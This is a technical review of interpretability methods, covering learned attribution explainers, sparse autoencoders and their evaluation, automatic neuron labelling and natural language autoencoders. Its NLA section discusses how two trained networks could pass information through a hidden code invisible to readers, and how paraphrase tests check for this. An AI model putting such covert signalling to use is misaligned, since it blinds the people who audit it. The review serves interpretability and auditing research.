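An explainer with an error of 0.01 on 99 percent of inputs and 1 on the rest has almost the same average error as one with 0.02 everywhere. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) gives an example from a pizza review that a classifier labeled negative. The slow method highlighted "not amazing". The learned explainer instead highlighted "Better than", from a sentence praising the pizza.

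Their remedy is to predict which explanations will be poor and spend extra computation on those. They tested two predictors, the variation in explanations among 20 explainers trained from different random seeds and the output of a separate network trained to predict the explainer's error. When the predictor indicates a poor explanation, the method runs a sampling estimate and returns a weighted average of that estimate and the learned explanation, with weights chosen to minimize error on held-out data. The average can be more accurate than either one because they make different mistakes. On two of the four datasets, the sampling estimates were worse than the learned explanations, so switching to them increased the error, while the weighted average reduced it.

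On a dataset of toxic and harmless text, the learned explainer's mean squared error was 0.032. For the half of the inputs that looked most reliable, it was below 0.007, so the other half averaged at least 0.057. The warning signs therefore separated more accurate explanations from less accurate ones, and on the two text datasets the error-predicting network did almost as well as a perfect ranking. On Yelp, using the weighted average for the 20 percent of reviews with the strongest warnings also improved the worst explanations. The worst 4 percent then agreed with the slow method better than the worst 10 percent had before.

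Disagreement between seeds is a less dependable warning of errors. When Yang and colleagues retrained their MNLI explainer on the same data with different seeds, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.77 with one another but only 0.42 with the teacher's. Noise in the teacher explains some of this gap, but the explainers evidently share many of their errors.

The explainer's accuracy also falls on unfamiliar data. When Yang and colleagues applied their Yelp classifier and its explainer to film reviews, the explainer's correlation with the teacher fell from 0.61 to about 0.50. That was still slightly better than KernelSHAP with 100 samples (0.46), which took over 90 times as long. They still advise against explaining predictions in a new domain without verification.

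This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and the phrase is missing from the explainer's training data, the loss doesn't train the explainer to highlight it. The error-predicting network has no examples of the phrase either. KernelSHAP would at least run the model with and without the phrase. Auditors should therefore use the slow method on unusual or high-stakes inputs, even when the learned explainer's average error is low.

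### Copying the teacher's faults

An explainer that perfectly imitates a trusted method also reproduces its mistakes. Shapley values depend heavily on how features are hidden. By default, FastSHAP hides them using a stand-in model trained to predict the classifier's output from partly masked inputs. Ideally, the stand-in gives the classifier's average output over all inputs that share the visible features.

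Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for an enlarged heart and 0 otherwise, and ignores the hospital tag. Half of all patients have enlarged hearts, but 90 percent of those with the tag do. For a tagged patient with an enlarged heart, the stand-in outputs 0.5 with nothing visible, 0.9 with only the tag visible, and 1 whenever the heart is visible. The tag's Shapley value is then 0.2, although the classifier never uses the tag. The axiom that irrelevant features get zero still holds, because it applies to the stand-in's outputs, which the tag does affect.

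Jethani and colleagues intend this, since they want scores to reflect the information each feature carries. To find out what the classifier uses, one could instead fill hidden regions with pixels from other X-rays. The tag would then score exactly zero, but the classifier would have to classify composite images unlike those it was trained on. FastSHAP was similarly accurate with either way of hiding features, so its accuracy can't be used to decide which one is right.

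Tests of these slower methods give mixed results. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP's rankings with how sensitive models were to each feature. The correlation was 0.63 for house-price models but only 0.29 for wine-quality models, which use eleven correlated chemical measurements. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features from a sparse autoencoder and then intervened on each feature inside the model. For a linear classifier, SHAP's scores correlated at 0.26 with how much a feature mattered and at −0.05 with the direction of its effect. An explainer that copied these scores perfectly would be just as unreliable about direction.

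Some checks can't detect such faults. In *GRAIL*, the scores from both the exact calculation and its fast imitation add up to the model's output. This helps guard against arithmetic errors, but scores that credit the wrong features can have the same total. *DeepFaith* filters its training examples, but this removes only the faults that its metrics penalize.

### Large language models

Recent work extends imitation to language models, where removing parts of a long prompt and rerunning the model is expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each of its many attention heads draws on each earlier piece of text. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ per head and scores a passage s by

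$$\tau(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

where ℓ is the layer and h the head. To train the coefficients, they delete random parts of example prompts and measure how the probability of the model's original response changes. Explaining a new response then takes no deletions. AT2 performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for every example, at a fraction of the cost. Using it to remove unimportant passages from prompts also improved the models' answers on HotpotQA.

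AT2 has an advantage over an explainer that reads only the text. It receives the target model's attention weights for the response being explained, so its scores can change when the model processes a familiar-looking prompt in an unusual way. It will still miss any influence that those weights don't reflect.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe what existing interpretability methods had found, including which input tokens influenced an answer. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to generalize to new questions. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were much more capable. This suggests that the explanations draw partly on the model's own internals. But Li and colleagues use the existing methods' results as ground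 truth, so the scores measure agreement with those methods.

The right Shapley values are also less clear for a language model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that developers have to decide whether to explain a single token, the whole response or the correctness of the answer, and whether the features are tokens, sentences or documents. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) notes that the usual guarantees assume the model always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually sample their outputs at random, and only some implementations of the calculation keep the guarantees.

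### Refusing to explain

Another option is to withhold poor explanations, which requires a definition of "poor". Monteiro Paes and colleagues define a poor explanation as one far from the slow method's, so their warning signs can't flag a case where the slow method is wrong. Stradiotti and colleagues instead test for faithfulness, stability and plausibility in REX, their filter for withholding predictions.

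REX did well in simulated tests on five datasets, where its chance of ranking a good explanation above a poor one was between 0.67 and 0.99 (guessing gives 0.5). But a fixed rule computes the simulated labels from the explanation and its faithfulness and stability scores, all of which REX receives as input. The results show that REX can learn the rule, but not whether the rule is good.

The highest score, 0.99, came from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. There the rule counts an explanation as implausible if it gives any weight to sex or race. If the model uses race, an accurate explanation has to mention it, so REX learns to reject that explanation as low quality. An auditor who saw only the accepted explanations would conclude that the model ignores race.

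Football fans rated explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot. They judged how well each explanation matched the way they would explain the estimate themselves, so the ratings measure only plausibility. REX scored 0.64 and the best alternative scored 0.53, after Stradiotti and colleagues dropped the explanations on which raters disagreed most. A filter like REX could still help an audit if it recorded which criterion each rejected explanation failed, so that auditors could read the faithful but implausible ones first.

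## What does training for sparsity do to dictionaries of model features and their labels?

Training for sparsity favors dictionaries that merge features that tend to occur together, so entries can fail to activate in some cases they appear to cover. Automatic labels are a poor way to detect these gaps, because a label scores well if it roughly predicts when an entry is active.

### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

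The explainers covered so far mostly assign scores to parts of the input, such as words or pixels. A sparse autoencoder instead explains the activations inside a language model. There is no slower method whose output it could be trained to match, because nobody can list the features an activation contains.

The approach assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. For example, the activation for the word "Canada" might combine "country", "North America" and "starts with C" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*). A model can represent more concepts than there are numbers in an activation, so the directions overlap and the individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning.

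An encoder turns the activation x into a list z of thousands of strengths, one for each unit in the dictionary, and most of them are zero. A decoder multiplies each unit's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

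The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the units' strengths multiplied by a weight λ, and it pushes most of the strengths to zero. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the k strongest units. In both cases, researchers call the average number of active units L0.

The loss doesn't measure whether a unit's direction matches a concept. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild every activation perfectly, using only one active unit for each, and still offer no insight into the model.

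### Why a merged dictionary scores better

Suppose that 10 percent of the words in a text start with S, and a tenth of those are the word "short". Suppose also that the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with one unit for each concept then needs two active units to reconstruct the activation for "short".

Training can avoid this by changing the second unit's direction to a blend of "short" and "starts with S". That unit can then rebuild the whole activation for "short" by itself, with a strength of √2, while the "starts with S" unit stays at zero.

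| Dictionary | Total strength on "short" | Total strength on other S-words | Reconstruction error | Average total strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per concept | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.110 |
| "Starts with S" merged into "short" | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 0.104 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so the merged one has the lower loss for any positive λ. However, its "starts with S" unit now misses a tenth of the words that start with S. Someone who looked at the words that activate it would see only S-words and have no reason to suspect that it misses any.

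Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They describe the degree of merging by a number δ, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and prove that the average total strength is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

Here p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present, and p₁₀ is the probability that only the more general one is. The total falls steadily as δ rises. (Their proof lets the blended direction be longer than 1, so its saving is slightly larger than the one in the table.)

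The features don't have to occur together every time. In an experiment on artificial activations, the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5 percent of its occurrences. The general feature's unit had a strength of 1 when the general feature appeared alone, but only 0.67 when both features were present.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma-2-2B, Google's small open language model. In one autoencoder, a unit is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A unit for variants of "short" is active there instead. Deleting the "short" unit's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction, deleting the unit no longer had a significant effect. The model had therefore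 represented the word's first letter, but in the dictionary that information was part of the "short" unit, where people would be unlikely to look for it.

They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The evidence comes from a single spelling task, and the figures for that task are probably too low because they count only cases in which the main unit is completely inactive and one other unit clearly takes over.

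More training doesn't correct absorption, because the merged dictionary has the lower loss. An auditor could be misled by a unit that seems to track deception but is inactive on one kind of deception because that kind has its own unit.

### Allowing too few active units

Absorption happens when one feature implies another, but too tight a limit on active units also mixes features that are merely correlated. Suppose concept B is present half the time when concept A is, and the autoencoder can use only one unit. If the unit's direction is A alone, the squared error is 0 when A appears by itself and 1 when both appear, for an average of 0.5. If the direction is A plus half of B, the error is 0.25 in both cases. The mixed direction halves the average error, although it matches neither concept.

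Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations with 50 known features, with an average of 11 present at a time. They trained an autoencoder that could use only 5 units at a time, and its reconstruction error was 2.73. Under the same limit, a dictionary containing the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. They also proved that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

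Negative correlations between features cause mixing too. Texts about French poetry rarely mention Harry Potter, so a unit for French poetry may acquire a negative "Harry Potter" component. In these experiments, setting the limit too low corrupted every unit. Setting it too high also mixed features, but many units stayed correct.

Researchers usually compare designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and choosing the one with the lower error. In this experiment, they would reject the correct dictionary if they used that method.

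For a real language model, nobody knows the right value of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from how similar the units' directions are to one another, since mixing the same features into many units makes their directions more similar. In Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on concept-detection tasks peaked near that value. They note that many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100. They recommend the similarity measure more for ruling out bad values than for finding the best one.

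Karvonen and colleagues instead suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between different uses, partly because sparser dictionaries are often easier to interpret. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, sparser dictionaries gain some of that readability by losing accuracy.

### Benchmarks beyond reconstruction

SAEBench tests how well reconstruction and sparsity predict practical usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics. One metric, sparse probing, measures how well one or a few units can detect a known concept, such as a text's language. Another, RAVEL, tests whether editing units can change one fact without changing others. For example, a successful edit could make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the city's language.

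Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better results on other metrics. The Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes together, was slightly worse than the leading designs at reconstruction. But in the usual range of L0, it did best on five of the eight metrics, including absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL. Increasing the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 units generally improved reconstruction for every design, but it worsened absorption in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka.

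Some of these metrics have since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's tests. Two of them delete the units linked to a concept and measure the effect on simple classifiers. When these two tests deleted 500 units, their scores fell as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that an untrained dictionary is better. On artificial data with known features, one of them became negatively correlated with the dictionary's true quality. Matryoshka's lead on these two metrics is therefore weak evidence, but its results on the other three still count in its favour.

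The other tests in the audit were sounder but often too noisy to detect the small differences researchers care about. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measurements could distinguish the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Reconstruction error is the most precise measurement researchers have, but it can give the wrong dictionary the better score.

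### Comparisons with random networks

The same tests can also be applied where there is little or nothing to discover. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then labeled 100 units per dictionary, and a judge used the labels to recognize where each unit was active.

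In many settings, the label scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially for larger models. The scores fell to near chance in a control that used new random numbers as the input for every occurrence of a word. The method therefore depends on some consistent structure, but the text itself seems to provide enough. In one untrained model, a unit was active on the word "trainers". Such a unit is easy to label correctly, even though the label describes nothing the model has learned.

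Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models that wasn't reflected in the label scores. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, while most units in random models responded to one word or a few even in later layers. The paper claims only that a high average label score isn't evidence that sparse autoencoders have learned something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

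*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B. A variance explained of 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect reconstruction. The editing score comes from RAVEL. The two columns use different autoencoder designs.

| Restriction on training | Variance explained | Editing score |
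|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions stay close to random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The paper reports that its baselines match full training, with label scores of 0.87 and 0.90, for example. But the closest matches mostly come from the version whose directions could move during training, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That limit still leaves room for a good deal of learning. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature, and training within the limit can raise that to about 0.6. The versions with fully random parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing.

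The exception is sparse probing, where a single unit detected concepts with 70 percent accuracy when directions were fixed at random, the same as with full training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of units, some will match any given concept by chance. Their result also weakens the defence that sparse autoencoders do better at this task than the raw numbers in the activation. Karvonen and colleagues found that every autoencoder did significantly better than the raw numbers, which reached 65 percent on the same layer of the same model, but that improvement evidently doesn't require learned directions.

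Korznikov and colleagues also generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four designs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so missing them barely raises it. The test was hard because about 20 features were present at a time in activations of only 100 numbers. In an easier version where all features were equally common, the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of units for each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another design recovered 3 out of 3,200.

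The TopK result is a good argument that the method can work, and Matryoshka's absorption scores suggest that better designs can reduce specific faults. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general. Heap and colleagues also note that earlier work on chess, where features are easier to verify, found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Auditors can still use these dictionaries to find candidate features to investigate, but a unit's failure to activate is poor evidence that a feature is absent.

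### Scoring a label by what it predicts

People can't label tens of thousands of units by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced an automatic method for neurons, the individual units of the original network, and researchers now use it for dictionary units too. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 is most active and writes a label. A simulator, which is also a language model, reads the label and new passages and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions and the neuron's real activity:

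$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \mathrm{corr}_d\bigl(\sigma(d \mid h),\ \phi(d)\bigr)$$

Here φ(d) is the neuron's activity at position d in the text, and σ(d | h) is the simulator's prediction from the label h. According to Bau Lab's teaching page *Automated Interpretability*, these scores fell steeply as the model under study got larger.

A label for a merely correlated concept can score well, and can even beat the correct label. Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 100 sarcastic passages in a set of 1,000. The set also has 100 passages that contain complaints, and 80 of those are sarcastic. The simulator identifies complaints perfectly but makes mistakes with sarcasm. Given the label "sarcasm", it marks 100 passages, and the unit is active on 70 of them. Given "complaints", it also marks 100, but the unit is active on 80 of them, so the wrong label scores higher.

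| Label | Passages marked | Correctly marked as active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sarcasm" (correct) | 100 | 70 | 0.67 |
| "Complaints" (wrong) | 100 | 80 | 0.78 |

The score depends on both whether the label is true and how well the simulator can apply it. Anyone who writes several labels and keeps the one that scores best would choose "complaints".

### Training the labellers on the score

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used this kind of selection to label all 458,752 neurons of a certain type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They work at Transluce, a research lab. Their method has several steps:

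1. A language model writes a pool of candidate labels for each neuron.
2. A simulator, trained to predict real neuron activity from labels, scores the candidates.
3. A second simulator trains on the labels that the first one scored highest.
4. A labelling model trains on the labels that the second simulator prefers, and then writes 25 new candidates per neuron, from which the simulator again picks the best.

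Sampling several labels and keeping the highest-scoring one can help a great deal. For one neuron that responds to fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", four of five sampled labels were vague or wrong and scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed the fragments and scored 0.86. Sampling more labels predictably raised the best score, and the final labels averaged 0.61, versus 0.55 for labels written by people.

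The comparison with people uses the same kind of score that selected the labels and trained the labeller, so it shows that the optimization worked but not that the automatic labels are truer than the human ones. The simulator and the labeller also take turns learning from each other's output, so they could develop shared conventions. The risk is smaller than for L2X and its predictor, because the simulator must always predict real neuron activity and the candidate labels start as ordinary English. Choi and colleagues report that the labels look similar in quality to human ones, but scoring them with a simulator that had no part in the training would be a better test.

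The choice of test passages can also hide a label that is too broad. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues scored labels on the 20 passages with the highest activity and five random ones. Suppose that a unit responds only to dogs, which appear in 0.2 percent of passages, but its label is "animals", which appear in 1 percent. The label fits all 20 top passages, even though the unit would be inactive on four out of five passages that mention animals. The chance that any of the five random passages mentions an animal other than a dog is about 4 percent, so the test will usually miss the error.

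*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses two sanity checks to look for such weaknesses in 18 metrics. The first checks whether a score falls when a concept's annotations lose correct examples, and the second checks whether it falls when they gain incorrect ones. Many common metrics fail at least one check, including those that use a mixture of top-activating and random passages and those that use only highly active passages. A metric that fails the second check can't penalize a label like "animals" for being too broad.

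Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single label tends to be vague. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits its first, broad description of a neuron into simple parts, groups them into separate meanings, and then repeatedly revises each description using the neuron's measured activity. This should make labels more precise, but it also optimizes them more strongly for predicting activity, which increases the need for an independent test.

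### Testing whether a label describes what a unit does

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 labels from the study by Bills and colleagues in two ways. The first test checked whether a neuron was active on text that fits its label. Even among the 0.6 percent of neurons that GPT-4's own assessment treated as well explained, about a third of the activity the labels predicted didn't occur (a precision of 0.64), and the labels missed half of the activity that did (a recall of 0.50).

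In the second test, intervening on the neurons gave no evidence that they affected how the model used the concept in the label. The labels may still be right about when the neurons were active. A model may spread a concept over many neurons, so that changing one has little effect. So even an accurate label of this kind can describe information that is present in a neuron without the model relying on that neuron for it.

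The opposite error is also possible. A label such as "the word short" would predict the activity of Gemma's "short" unit almost perfectly, but it would leave out that the model also relied on the unit to spell the word, which became clear only when the unit was deleted.

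## What happens when text explanations of activations are trained to allow reconstruction?

Training text explanations so that a network can reconstruct the activation from them makes them more informative, but it doesn't make them true. In the two studies that tracked this most closely, false claims stayed common or became more common as reconstruction improved, and the writing got worse.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), published in May 2026, describes an activation with a passage of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a list of units that someone still has to label.

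### From activation to text and back

An NLA needs three copies of the same language model. The target model stays frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation.

A language model first converts each word it receives into a vector called an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer a fixed prompt to describe a vector, and they replace the embedding of a placeholder word in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map converts its final activation into an estimate of the original activation.

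Let h be the activation, rescaled to length 1, z the text, and AR(z) the reconstructor's estimate. Training minimizes the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\bigl[\|h-AR(z)\|_2^2\bigr]$$

where AV is the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}$$

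Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0.7 means the error is 30 percent of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the text and always guessed the average.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that these formulas don't constrain what z means. A string of meaningless characters would therefore score just as well if the reconstructor could decode it. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly.

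### What keeps the text readable

In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model. The verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. In some of these runs, the text degenerated into garble while FVE rose, which shows that the score can improve even when the explanations are unreadable.

Training now begins with a warm start. The researchers cut texts off at random points, record the target model's activation at each cut, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need at that point to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

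Claude writes the summaries from the text without access to the activation, so they are guesses about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The guesses strongly affect what the explanations say but have very little effect on reconstruction accuracy. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) started an NLA on implausible summaries. It reached nearly the usual reconstruction accuracy, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

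After the warm start, the two networks train together. Each step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each description, and the description earns a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖².
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that earned more than the others for the same activation.
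4. Ordinary regression adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the originals.

The network that scores the descriptions therefore changes along with the network that writes them, as in L2X, where the selector and predictor developed a code. To discourage such a code, training also penalizes the verbalizer using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far its probabilities for each next word have moved from those it had after the warm start.

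Garbled text incurs a large penalty because the warm-started verbalizer would almost never produce it. But a fluent false sentence can incur as small a penalty as a fluent true one, so the penalty preserves readability much better than accuracy.

### What changed as reconstruction improved

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount.

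They checked whether the explanations became more informative with five tests in which they knew some of what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores improved on all five during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83 to 86 percent, so the warm start had already provided nearly all of its accuracy. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on every test, so the results don't show that the explanations revealed anything a reader of the text would miss.

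FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but did best on four of the five tests.

Writing quality fell steadily, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected because nothing rewarded it. Applying a logarithm to the reward may have contributed. In informal experiments without the logarithm, the writing was substantially better at the same FVE, although training was slower.

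The rate of false claims about the input text was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Most false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and Anthropic advises reading the explanations for themes. The flat rate is puzzling because deleting true claims from an explanation hurt reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, so training for reconstruction should have favored true claims.

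More training can make explanations less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained 12 NLAs for the open model Qwen3-8B, using four versions of the method. Scores on all of their evaluations improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing when a piece of prose was written and how the model might have solved a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details more useful for reconstruction may have displaced the ones an auditor would want. Performance on other tasks, such as revealing a secret word a model had learned to conceal, kept improving for most of training, so no single stopping point would suit every use.

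### Looking for a hidden code

A verbalizer and reconstructor could use fluent English and still communicate through a private code, such as their choice of synonyms or the order of the passages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes would break a code that relied on exact wording or order, and FVE would collapse. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

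Two other rewrites, removing contradictory claims and compressing the explanation to two or three sentences, lowered FVE substantially, and the drop may have grown late in training. Both also remove ordinary information, so the drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar check on a released NLA. When an outside model paraphrased an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1 percent as far as it did when the explanation was replaced with that of a different activation.

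This is good evidence against codes in the wording, but none of these tests can detect a code in the content. For example, a verbalizer and reconstructor could learn to use the name of one Korean king as a signal for Korean history in general. A paraphrase or French translation would keep the name, so FVE would barely change, but the explanation would still contain a false claim whenever the text was about someone else.

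False details seem to help the reconstructor. The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) describes an NLA for the open model Qwen 3.6-27B in which about 90 percent of the names, numbers and quotations had no support in the input. Replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219, while changing the topics and style but keeping the details lowered it by 0.072. On Anthropic's released NLAs, the same changes lowered FVE by 0.394 and 0.103. This is a single informal study by a first-time poster, so it needs repeating.

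The wrong king's name may lead to a better estimate of the activation than the phrase "a Korean ruler" even if the networks share no private convention. An outside reader would also infer from the name that the text is about Korean history. Either way, the verbalizer gets a higher reward for the false name.

Copying the input is another way to score well without explaining anything. The Claude NLAs sometimes quote sentences from the input, but they can't reproduce all of it, because an explanation is under 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and the training inputs are longer. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 12 consecutive positions instead of one. On average, its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the input reached an FVE of 0.64, compared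 with about 0.8 for the 12-position NLA. An NLA can therefore get much of a good score by repeating words that the auditor could already read.

### Separate scores for usefulness, support and writing

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured three properties of explanations separately. The same language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judges all three but receives different material for each.

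To measure usefulness, the judge receives only the explanation and answers questions about the source text. It identifies properties such as the topic or tense, picks the true continuation of the text from ten candidates, and predicts whether the target model answered, refused or asked for clarification. To measure support, the judge receives both the explanation and the source text, splits the explanation into claims, and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. Assertion risk is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported, excluding predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, which the source text can't confirm or refute. To measure writing quality, the judge receives only the explanation and counts defects such as unclear wording, contradictions and repetition.

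One source sentence gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation instead gives three names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. These contradict both the source and one another, so the explanation loses marks for both support and writing. A reader could still learn from it that the sentence was about someone's real name.

All four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models showed the same mixture of useful information and false detail.

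| Target model | Properties of the source identified | True continuation picked | Assertion risk | Share of text in such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

To see how this develops, Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs from the start for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and a third open model, Apertus-v1.5-8B. They combined assertion risk R and the number of writing defects D into an index,

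$$I(t)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

where t is the training step and 0 is the end of the warm start. The index rose as reconstruction improved. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

The explanations also came to contain more information specific to their own source. Lek and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked the judge who lent the book. They then compared the probability that the judge gave the right answer when it had the matching explanation with the probability when it had the explanation of the other text:

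$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

An explanation that mentions only the loan of a book scores zero. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred steps. This rise overstates the improvement, because part of the score comes from the wrong explanation misleading the judge. Given the matching explanation, the judge typically assigned the right answer a probability of about 60–67 percent after the warm start and about 68–82 percent later, where guessing gives 50 percent. Many explanations still left the judge unsure of a basic fact.

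### Why one study finds a flat rate and the other a rising one

The two studies' results conflict less than the correlations suggest. Writing defects make up half of Lek and colleagues' index, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing got worse. Late in training, assertion risk had risen by at most 11 percentage points, to around 80 percent, a relative increase of at most about a sixth. Writing defects had risen by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to about 1.5, so they had at least roughly doubled. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from writing defects. Two quantities that both rise during training can also easily be highly correlated even if neither drives the other.

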